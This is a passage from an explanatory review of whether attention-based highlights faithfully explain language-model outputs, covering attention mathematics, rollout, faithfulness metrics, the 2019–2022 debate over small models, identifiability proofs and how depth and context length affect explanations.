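# Faithfulness of attention-based explanations in language models of increasing size

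## Attention highlights, faithfulness and model size

An attention highlight is a ranking or colouring of the words in a language model's input, offered as an explanation of the model's output. A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which are built around a step called attention. In this step, each position in the text gathers information from other positions. An attention weight is the share of attention, between 0 and 1, that one position gives to another. The model computes these weights whenever it produces an output, and they are easy to draw as a heatmap, so people often show them to users as the reason for an answer.

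*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017), which introduced the Transformer, mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) spelled out the assumption behind attention highlights, that words with high attention weights are responsible for the output. Its opening example is a heatmap over a negative film review, from which a reader would naturally conclude that the word "waste" led to the model's prediction. Researchers have argued over that inference ever since. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2023) attributes the long debate to a lack of established criteria for judging explanations.

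Findings about the faithfulness of attention-based explanations in small models may not apply to larger ones. Much of the early testing used models with at most a few hundred million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the largest models now have hundreds of billions or more.

### From tokens to attention weights

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as two additions. An attention block adds information from other positions to the vector at each position, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a further calculation, done separately at each position. The running sum at a position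 is its residual stream. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) writes this sum, at any layer, as the original token vector plus the output of every earlier component. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each item in the vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities.

Each attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. The original Transformer had eight heads per block and stacks of six layers. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. It then scores how well the query at one position matches the key at another by taking their dot product. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

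Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the scores sᵢⱼ that position i has for each position j into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Their model uses keys of 64 numbers, so without the division a typical score would have a magnitude of about 8, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position.

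Softmax also makes the weights that a position gives out sum to 1, so even a head with nothing useful to copy must put its weight somewhere. Often most of it goes to an attention sink, usually the first token. In models that generate text, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so each position gives weight only to itself and earlier positions.

What a head adds to the residual stream at position i is the weighted sum

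Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ W

where xⱼ is the vector at position j and W is the head's combined value and output matrix. The weight is only one factor in each term. Suppose a head gives weight 0.55 to a position whose transformed vector xⱼW has length 0.1, and weight 0.08 to a position whose transformed vector has length 5. The contributions have lengths 0.055 and 0.40, so the position with the small weight moves the result about seven times as far. Ferrando and colleagues give this neglect of vector size as a limitation of relying on attention weights alone.

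Attention weights are also harder to interpret in deeper layers. In the first layer, the vector at the position of "good" represents the word "good". By the twentieth layer, it also contains information from many other positions, so a large weight on that position no longer shows which word supplied the information.

### Making one highlight out of many weights

When a model with six layers of eight heads processes a five-token sentence, the last position alone has 240 attention weights. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, it has 5,120, and more than a million if the text is a thousand tokens long. A highlight has only one number per token, so whoever makes it must decide how to combine the weights or which ones to discard.

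The plainest choice is an average. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, compare three highlights on the same models: the mean over all layers and heads, the mean over the heads of the last layer only, and attention rollout. For L layers of H heads, the overall mean gives token j the score

(1 / LH) · Σ over layers and heads of aₙⱼ

where n is the position that produces the output. To score sentences or paragraphs, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, add up the weights of all tokens in the passage across all heads and layers. A total of this kind favours long passages, since every extra token can only raise it.

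Another approach is to pick one head and ignore the others. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, do this in two ways. In one, they take the head in the last layer that contributes most to the answer and use its weights at the moment the model produces that answer. In the other, which they call MechLight, they search every layer for the head that most favours the given answer over a rival. One of their test texts places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara, while the model's memory from training has Newport. If the model answers "Ankara", the chosen head is the one with the largest value of

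(its contribution to the logit of "Ankara") − (its contribution to the logit of "Newport")

and the highlight shows where that head put its weight. This ties the choice of head to the output, though not the weights themselves. Sun and colleagues caution that attention weights are "not a causal guarantee of information flow", and that later components can erase what the chosen head wrote.

Attention rollout is an attempt to deal with the mixing of tokens across layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads of each layer into one matrix A and combine it with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection, the route by which a position keeps its own content. They then multiply the layers together:

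R = (½A(L) + ½I) × (½A(L−1) + ½I) × … × (½A(1) + ½I)

The row of R for the output position is the highlight. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the product as a sum over paths, where each path from an input token to the output position contributes its weights multiplied together. Suppose there are two tokens and two layers, and the second position gives the first token a weight of 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.5 in layer 2. The halving turns these into 0.30 and 0.25. Information from the first token can move to the second position in layer 2 (0.25), or move there in layer 1 and stay there in layer 2 (0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225). Rollout therefore gives the first token 0.475 and the second 0.525.

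The half-and-half split is assumed, not measured, and the product leaves out the feed-forward blocks and the size of the vectors that the heads move. Ferrando and colleagues report criticism of rollout for its simplistic assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which uses the method, applies words such as "influence" only to what the rollout matrices encode, not to how the model's internal vectors evolve. Abnar and Zuidema developed rollout on a model without a mask, and they warned that in models that generate text it will favour the first tokens unless the user corrects for how many positions can reach each one. They also proposed a variant, attention flow, which treats weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow. The computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, and it is little used.

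Two highlights of the same output can differ completely, so a finding that "attention" is or is not faithful applies only to the highlight the researchers built.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. People often confuse the two. A highlight is faithful if the marked tokens are the ones that caused the output.

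An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both, and the dangerous kind is plausible but unfaithful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the real basis of the prediction. They also argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions does not test it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that come with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, while learning nothing about how the model works.

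They also recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails, and a yes-or-no verdict will nearly always be no. Without a graded measure, nobody could say that highlights are more faithful in one model than in a model ten times its size.

### Measuring what caused an output

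The usual way to find out whether a token mattered is to take it away and run the model again. The leave-one-out effect of token i on an output y is

p(y | x) − p(y | x without xᵢ)

where x is the input and p is the model's probability. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to whole passages and use logarithms, log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without the passage). The choice of scale matters. A fall from 0.90 to 0.30 and a fall from 0.03 to 0.01 are the same on the logarithmic scale (about 1.1), but the first is thirty times the second in plain probability. The method is also expensive, since a text of N passages takes N + 1 runs of the model.

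A replacement effect is the same difference when another token takes the place of the original:

p(y | x) − p(y | x with xᵢ exchanged for x′ᵢ)

The result depends on what replaces the original token. Abnar and Zuidema use a marker for an unknown word, and Sun and colleagues use a padding token, which carries no meaning. Both are close to removing the token. Zhao and Shan use words that a second language model, RoBERTa, predicts for the gap, so the text still reads more or less naturally. They replace a random 30 per cent of the tokens at a time and calculate each token's importance from many such rounds. Removal scores also have flaws, partly because a text with missing tokens may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

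Single-token effects show what each token does alone. To test a highlight as a whole, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for judging explanations, use a pair of scores. Let m(x) be the model's confidence in its original output and r the set of highlighted tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the highlight is faithful, the model's confidence should fall sharply when the highlighted tokens are removed, giving a high comprehensiveness score. It should hold up when only those tokens remain, giving a low sufficiency score, which is good despite the name. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident without the highlighted tokens. Results depend on how many tokens count as highlighted, so DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. They also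 score random highlights of the same input as a baseline. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) still use both measures in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, with steps from 10 to 50 per cent.

DeYoung and colleagues also collected highlights from human annotators, and their film-review results show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. They compared attention with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the annotators, attention scored 0.417, LIME 0.280 and random highlights 0.259. On comprehensiveness, LIME scored highest at 0.187, followed by attention at 0.129 and random highlights at 0.058. These results illustrate the distinction but are not evidence about large Transformers, because the model used a single attention layer on top of an older kind of network.

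It is also possible to compare two rankings of the tokens, one by attention weight and one by removal effect. The common measure is Spearman rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (N(N² − 1))

where N is the number of tokens and D is the difference between a token's two ranks. It runs from 1 for identical rankings, through 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for reversed ones.

An invented example shows the calculation. A model processes "The film was not good" and gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.90.

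| Token | Attention weight | Rank | Removal effect | Rank | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.55 | 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 16 |
| film | 0.20 | 2 | 0.05 | 3 | 1 |
| was | 0.05 | 5 | 0.02 | 4 | 1 |
| not | 0.08 | 4 | 0.60 | 1 | 9 |
| good | 0.12 | 3 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 28, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 28) / (5 × 24) = −0.4. The highlight ranks "The" first, although removing it changes almost nothing, and "not" fourth, although removing it lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.30. If only one word is highlighted, comprehensiveness equals the effect of removing that word, which is 0.01 for "The" and 0.60 for "not". For sufficiency, suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.50 when it receives only "The" and 0.80 when it receives only "not". The scores are then 0.40 for "The" and 0.10 for "not", so "not" is again the better explanation.

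Much of the poor correlation comes from the first token, "The". If it is left out of both rankings, ρ rises to 0.2, which is weak but no longer negative. How researchers treat the first token can therefore change the sign of a result.

The example has another limit, whichever measure is used, because a heatmap scores each token separately, as if tokens acted independently. Here, "good" counts towards a negative verdict only because "not" comes before it. Jacovi and Goldberg list this independence among the assumptions behind heatmap explanations but do not endorse it.

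Jain and Wallace use Kendall's tau instead of Spearman's measure. Tau is the share of token pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite order. For the five tokens above, three pairs agree and seven disagree, which again gives −0.4, but in general the two measures give different values and are not interchangeable. Both give the order of unimportant tokens as much weight as the order of important ones. In a long document, most passages have almost no effect on the answer, so their order is close to noise. Liu and colleagues therefore use a statistical test to find the few passages whose removal has an exceptionally large effect, and measure how near the top a method ranks them.

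### What grows when a model grows

Model size means the number of parameters. Developers usually increase it by adding layers and heads and using longer vectors, and larger models often accept longer texts. Each of these changes could affect a highlight. Extra heads mean more weights to average, and extra layers mean more matrices to multiply in rollout. The weights sum to 1 over the tokens, so a longer text lowers the mean weight, from 0.2 for five tokens to 0.00001 for a hundred thousand.

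These quantities do not always increase together. The smallest model that Tropeano and colleagues tested, Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters, has 36 layers, the same number as the 8-billion version. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, has only 32. Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, also has 32 layers, and some of the parameters added in Llama-3 store a vocabulary that grew from 32,000 items to 128,256.

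Parameter count is an even poorer measure of size for mixture-of-experts models. Each mixture-of-experts layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small routing component that sends each token through only a few of them. A model might have 200 billion parameters and use 20 billion for any given token. It would then need about as much compute per token as a 20-billion-parameter model, but its stored knowledge may be closer to that of a 200-billion-parameter model. Neither figure determines the number of attention heads, because the extra parameters are usually in the experts.

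Comparisons across model sizes are cleanest within one family, because its models share a design and training data. Liu and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Zhao and Shan used three sizes each of GPT and OPT models, the smallest with about 350 million parameters and the largest with between 6 and 7 billion. Even within a family, depth and width usually change together, so a trend with size is not enough to identify its cause.

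### Three claims about size

Discussions of attention in large models tend to mix three claims that need different evidence. One is that highlights are poor at every size. Low scores across a range of models, close to those of random highlights, would support this claim even without a trend. If the highlights' rank correlation with removal effects were 0.1 in both a 300-million-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model, highlights would be poor in both, and size would not be the reason.

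The claim that highlights get worse with size is stronger. Supporting it requires running the same test on the same kind of highlight and the same task in models of several sizes, and finding that the score falls as size increases, say from 0.5 to 0.2. A bad result from one large model cannot establish this, and neither can general arguments about complexity. Zhao and colleagues expect the decisions of larger models to be harder to interpret, because the models are more complex inside and explanations take more computation. This expectation is reasonable, but it is not a measurement of highlights.

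The remaining claim is that some attention heads stay informative at every size tested. It concerns selected heads rather than averages, so it can be true alongside either of the others. In a model with 1,024 heads, a head that puts 0.9 of its weight on the decisive token adds less than 0.001 to that token's score when all heads are averaged. A test of the average can therefore miss a highly informative head.

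## Experiments on small models, 2019 to 2022

The first tests of attention highlights used small networks, each trained for one task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. As Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, the debate mostly concerned text classifiers built on a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network). A BiLSTM reads a text forwards and backwards, one token at a time, and carries a running state along. The state at each token, hₜ, therefore contains information about the surrounding tokens as well. A single attention mechanism then gives each state a weight αₜ and adds up the weighted states:

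c = Σₜ αₜ hₜ

The output layer computes the label from c. Each token has exactly one weight, so researchers did not have to decide how to combine weights across heads or layers.

These networks were tiny by current standards. Jain and Wallace used 300-dimensional word vectors and a hidden size of 128. With their film-review vocabulary of about 13,900 words, the word vectors have roughly 4.2 million parameters and the BiLSTM roughly another half a million. A model with 70 billion parameters is about 15,000 times as large.

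### Correlation with gradients and removal effects

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a token's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on reviews, tweets, news articles, hospital discharge summaries, question answering, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

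They compared attention with leave-one-out effects and gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a token's input changes very slightly. The table gives mean values of Kendall's tau for some of their datasets, with a range where the figure differed between predicted labels. The last column is for a simpler network, which they called the "average" model.

| Dataset | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, simple encoder |
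|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.44 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI 2) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

The BiLSTM correlations are positive but weak. Jain and Wallace conceded that the order of unimportant words adds noise to tau. But that noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out effects, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between attention and leave-one-out effects.

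The comparison of encoders, the parts of the networks that turn words into states, matters most for the question of size. In the simple feed-forward encoder, each token's state depends only on that token's word vector. The correlation between attention and leave-one-out effects was about 0.375 higher on average with this encoder than with the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem comes from computing attention over states that any word in the text may have influenced, then displaying the weights on the original words.

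The two networks are nearly the same size. With the film-review vocabulary, both have 4.2 million parameters in their word vectors and comparatively few elsewhere. The gap is therefore early evidence that mixing context weakens the match between attention weights and the causes of the output, and that this can happen without a large difference in parameter count. The simple encoder was much less accurate at question answering, so its 0.84 on bAbI comes from a network that was poor at the task. On text classification, the two were about equally accurate, and the gap was still large.

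### How many items must go before the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran only the output layer. This tests whether a weight reflects the importance of the state it multiplies, regardless of which words are mixed into that state. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels.

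Removing a single item usually did not change the model's decision. In 84 to 90 per cent of cases, neither removing the top-weighted sentence nor removing a random one changed the decision of recurrent networks that attended to sentences. This alone does not show that attention-based explanations are unfaithful, because some documents repeat the relevant information.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in descending order of attention weight until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. Ranking by attention often did better than a random order, but ranking by gradient did better still. In every network with a context-mixing encoder, the test cases where gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention ranking outnumbered the reverse by a factor of at least 1.6. In networks that attended to every word of a document, the decision often stayed the same after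 all the highly weighted words were removed, and changed only after many words with tiny weights were removed too.

They also varied how far the encoder mixed context. Decisions changed after fewer removals when each state drew on only a few neighbouring words than when a recurrent encoder had read the whole text. With no mixing, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. Part of this drop occurred because decisions were more fragile in the networks without mixing, where random removal also changed them sooner. Fragility less easily explains why attention improved relative to gradients, and that improvement is consistent with Jain and Wallace's encoder comparison.

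### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace's other experiment was more controversial. They shuffled the attention weights of a trained network at random, 100 times per text, and recorded the median change in the output. For one negative film review, which the network scored 0.01, the median change was 0.006.

They also searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference between sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most 0.69. For many texts they found alternatives close to the maximum. In the film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. The main exception was diabetes detection in hospital records, where a few words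 are enough to identify a positive case and moving weight away from them changed the output.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found a likely reason. Write each state as a part m that all states share plus a part dₜ of its own. The weights sum to 1, so

c = Σₜ αₜ (m + dₜ) = m + Σₜ αₜ dₜ

If the hidden states differ little from one another, the attention weights barely affect their weighted average, c. Mohankumar and colleagues measured the states' similarity with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all states. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 in their LSTMs, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

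They then trained the same kind of network with a penalty on conicity. Accuracy stayed broadly similar, shuffling the attention weights now changed the output, and agreement with gradients usually rose. Pearson's correlation, which compares values rather than ranks, rose from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews but fell slightly on SNLI, from 0.58 to 0.51. The penalty adds no parameters, so two networks of the same size can differ widely in how far their attention weights can be trusted.

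Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but not their experiment with substituted weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights freely for each text, without showing that any actual model would produce them. Film reviews average 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many different sets of weights can give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the words that attention highlights may be one valid explanation among several.

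"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) proposed four tests of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. One trained the network with equal weights on every token. On news topics, this lowered the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) only from 0.964 to 0.960. The paper concluded that such datasets cannot settle the dispute, because the network does not need attention there. Another test retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. They were stable on short film-review sentences but varied a great deal on negative diabetes cases, which makes the alternative weights found for those cases less impressive.

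They also trained a second full network, the adversary, to copy the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On IMDB, its attention diverged from the original's by 0.405 on average, with no loss of accuracy. A trained model can therefore produce very different attention weights, although Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had made this look easier than it is.

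Their remaining test gave ready-made weights to a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
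| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's attention weights pick out words that are useful to another network, while the adversary's mostly do not. This does not fully establish that the BiLSTM's weights are faithful, because a word can be informative about the label even if the BiLSTM did not rely on it.

These results also depended on the choice of task. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) trained networks with equal attention weights on a wider range of tasks. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on IMDB but by 41.8 points on SNLI, from 75.7 to about 34, which is chance level with three labels. They argued that attention in single-text classification works only as a gate on each word, so findings from that setting may not carry over to other tasks. This is a fair objection to the shuffling experiments but a weaker one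 to the correlation results. Equal weights also lowered accuracy by about 31 points on the CNN questions, yet Jain and Wallace had found a leave-one-out correlation of only 0.16 on that dataset, which shows that a network can depend heavily on attention even when its weights rank the inputs badly.

### The same tests on early Transformers

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) repeated the correlation test on DistilBERT, a six-layer Transformer with about 66 million parameters. It compared attention rollout with LIME and four gradient-based methods on five datasets. Mean tau was between 0.05 and 0.27, which looks like a further decline from the BiLSTM.

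However, the other methods had also stopped agreeing with each other. LIME's correlation with DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, was 0.07 on IMDB and 0.003 on pairs of questions from the website Quora. Rollout's correlation with DeepLIFT on IMDB was higher, at 0.25. Only closely related methods, such as integrated gradients and a variant built on it, still agreed moderately well, at 0.39 to 0.55. Low agreement in a Transformer therefore cannot count as a failure of attention in particular, and Neely and colleagues urged researchers to stop using rank correlation to evaluate explanations. Their objection is weaker against comparisons with leave-one-out effects, which they did not include, because these directly measure how removing a token changes the output.

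### Tokens that count against the prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so a highlight presents every marked token as a reason for the output, even if the token made that output less likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) built a test for this problem in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They take the input with the largest explanation weight, ignoring its sign, and use leave-one-out to measure how removing it changes the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the weight is positive but removing the input raises that confidence, the case counts as a violation. In one example, a model is given a photograph and the question "What is the girl eating?" and answers "donut". When they removed the tenth of the image with the most attention, the model's confidence in "donut" rose by 0.12. Jain and Wallace's leave-one-out measure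 could not detect such cases because it recorded the size of a change but not its direction.

The test covered nine explanation methods and nine datasets. These are some of the average violation rates:

| Explanation | Recurrent, convolutional and similar networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 0.434 |
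| Attention × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Generic attention attribution (attention and gradients from all layers) | not applicable | 0.212 |

In the Transformers, raw attention from the last layer was barely better than random weights. The two columns do not isolate the effect of architecture, because both Transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answered questions about images, while the other networks mostly classified text.

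Liu, Li and colleagues attribute the failure of raw attention mainly to its lack of a sign, which means it cannot show that an input counts against the prediction. For example, the model labels a restaurant review containing "good service" and "horrible garbage" as negative, and raw attention can only present both phrases as support for that label. On Yelp reviews, multiplying the attention weights by the sign of the gradient lowered the violation rate from 0.31 to 0.16. Multiplying by the gradient's size alone lowered it to 0.15, and multiplying by the full gradient lowered it to 0.02. Raw attention therefore also often ranks an input with little effect at the top, and this fault matters about as much as the missing sign.

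They also added layers to their recurrent and convolutional text classifiers. Violations rose with the number of layers for almost all explanation methods on both datasets. Of the experiments from this period, this one comes closest to testing the effect of size, but each of the deeper networks still had only one attention mechanism.

### From one attention layer to a decoder

Most current language models are decoders, the kind of Transformer that generates text, and several of the early experimental designs do not transfer to them. In a BiLSTM classifier, the attention weights feed straight into the output layer, so researchers can replace them and hold everything else fixed. In a decoder with 32 layers, replacing the weights in layer 5 changes the vectors from which layers 6 to 32 compute their own weights. Because the replacement also changes these later computations, an unchanged output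 cannot be interpreted as it was in Jain and Wallace's experiment.

Counting removals until the decision changes also works poorly for language models. A changed decision is significant when there are five labels, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a trivial edit may turn "great" into "good". Serrano and Smith warned that decision changes are probably too coarse a signal for language modelling. They added that multi-head attention and the lower layers of large models might behave differently from the single final layer they had studied.

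The objection that a network may not need its attention is much weaker for a decoder, where only attention moves information between positions. The encoder comparisons are harder to extrapolate to decoders. Every layer of a decoder mixes in more context, which suggests that attention highlights should become less faithful with depth. But the residual stream also carries each token's own vector forward, and single heads may stay informative. Researchers between 2019 and 2022 varied the encoder, the task, the training objective and the number of layers, but none ran the same test on a small and a large version of one language model.

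## Mathematical results on depth, context length and attention weights

Researchers can derive some effects of making a model larger from only its number of layers, the length of the text it reads and the width of its heads, without comparing a small model with a large one in tests. None of the formulas includes parameter count, so each result relates to model size only through the quantities that usually grow with it.

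### Different weights with the same output

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) called attention weights identifiable if the output of the attention head determines them. They proved that the weights are generally not identifiable when the text has more tokens than the head has dimensions, give or take one.

Take the position that produces the answer and write its weights as a row a of n numbers, one per token. Stack the transformed value vectors xⱼW of all tokens into a matrix T with n rows. The head's output at that position is then aT. Each transformed vector comes from a value vector of only d numbers, so T has rank at most d. However many tokens there are, no more than d rows are independent of each other. If n is larger than d, there are at least n − d independent directions u for which uT = 0, and adding any of them to the weights changes nothing:

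(a + u)T = aT

Attention weights must sum to 1, so the entries of u must sum to 0. This extra equation leaves at least n − d − 1 directions. The weights must also be nonnegative. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough step in any remaining direction keeps them all positive.

For a context of 4,096 tokens and a head of 128 dimensions, this gives at least 4,096 − 128 − 1 = 3,967 free directions. With 100,000 tokens, there are at least 99,871. These minimums are the same for a model with one billion parameters as for one with hundreds of billions if the text and head width are the same. The minimum is higher for larger models only if they read longer texts, and wider heads would lower it.

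Different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have one-number value vectors of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A highlight based on these weights would rank the middle token first in one case and last in the other, even though the rest of the model receives the same number.

However, the two sets of weights give different outputs when a token is removed. Removing the first token and rescaling the remaining weights changes the output to 2.25 with the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, but to 2.67 with the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. So although non-identifiability undermines inferences from a model's output to where it must have attended, it does not prove that the actual weights are a poor guide to removal effects.

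Brunner and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which splits the weights into a part that cancels out when multiplied by T and a remainder they call effective attention. In BERT, an encoder whose heads have 64 dimensions, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts approached 128 tokens. Raw attention peaked on the separator token in the middle layers, but effective attention did not. Effective attention can be negative, so it is awkward to display as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, "efficient" attention, whose values still form a probability distribution.

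Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that the proof doesn't account for how a head computes its weights. A head computes its scores from queries and keys. If each key has 64 numbers, the score matrix has rank at most 64, so the head cannot produce the scores that many alternative weights would need. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier and built 1,000 alternatives for each of a sample of film reviews with 66 to 128 tokens. Every alternative needed a score matrix of higher rank than the head allows. The objection resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about freely chosen weights, and it means that the count of 3,967 overstates how freely a real head's weights can vary. But it does not establish that the weights are unique, as Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge. Their test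 also changed the weights of every position at once, whereas a highlight shows the weights of a single position.

Non-identifiability affects any highlight that displays raw attention weights, or averages and rollouts built from them, when the text has more tokens than the head has dimensions. It does not affect shorter texts. Sharply focused heads are less affected because when one token has nearly all the weight, the other weights are close to zero and can barely decrease. Removal and replacement effects are unaffected because they do not use the weights.

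### Large weights on small value vectors

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured each token's attention weight and the norm of its transformed value vector xⱼW, which together determine the size of the token's contribution to a head's output. They ran BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 sequences from Wikipedia.

Within a head, the length of xⱼW had a standard deviation of about 22 per cent of its mean. Variation of that size would disturb a ranking only moderately if it were independent of the attention weight, but for some tokens, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separator tokens, −0.34 for the marker at the start of the input, and −0.25 for commas and full stops. For all other tokens it was only −0.06. Separators often received a great deal of weight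 in BERT's heads but contributed almost nothing to the output.

Common words also had short vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 is the most common) and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. Highlighting words by attention weight therefore misses one way BERT reduces the influence of uninformative words.

The mismatch between a token's attention weight and its contribution affects every highlight made from weights alone, whether it shows one head, an average or a rollout. The mismatch is largest for separators and punctuation and smaller among ordinary words. Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it scales corrects this for a single head, but length ignores direction, so two large contributions can still cancel if they point in opposite directions. The mathematics does not imply that the mismatch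 grows with depth or parameter count, and whether it does in practice depends on what the model learns in training.

### Counting routes through the layers

Rollout and attention flow trace attention through all layers, so they depend on the number of routes between a token and the answer. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, work with a formula for this number. A route starts at the token, ends at the position that produces the answer, and takes one step in each layer. At each step it either stays in place or moves to a later position, because a decoder's mask blocks movement in the other direction. If the token is D positions before the answer position, the route has to divide D places of forward movement among L layers. The number of ways to do this is

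N = C(D + L − 1, L − 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two layers and a token two places back, there are three routes: move two places in the first layer, two in the second, or one in each.

| Layers | Routes from the previous token | Routes from 100 tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 28 | about 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 80 | 80 | about 1 × 10⁵² |
| 126 | 126 | about 7 × 10⁶⁵ |

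The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 has 28 layers and the 72-billion version has 80. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, has 126.

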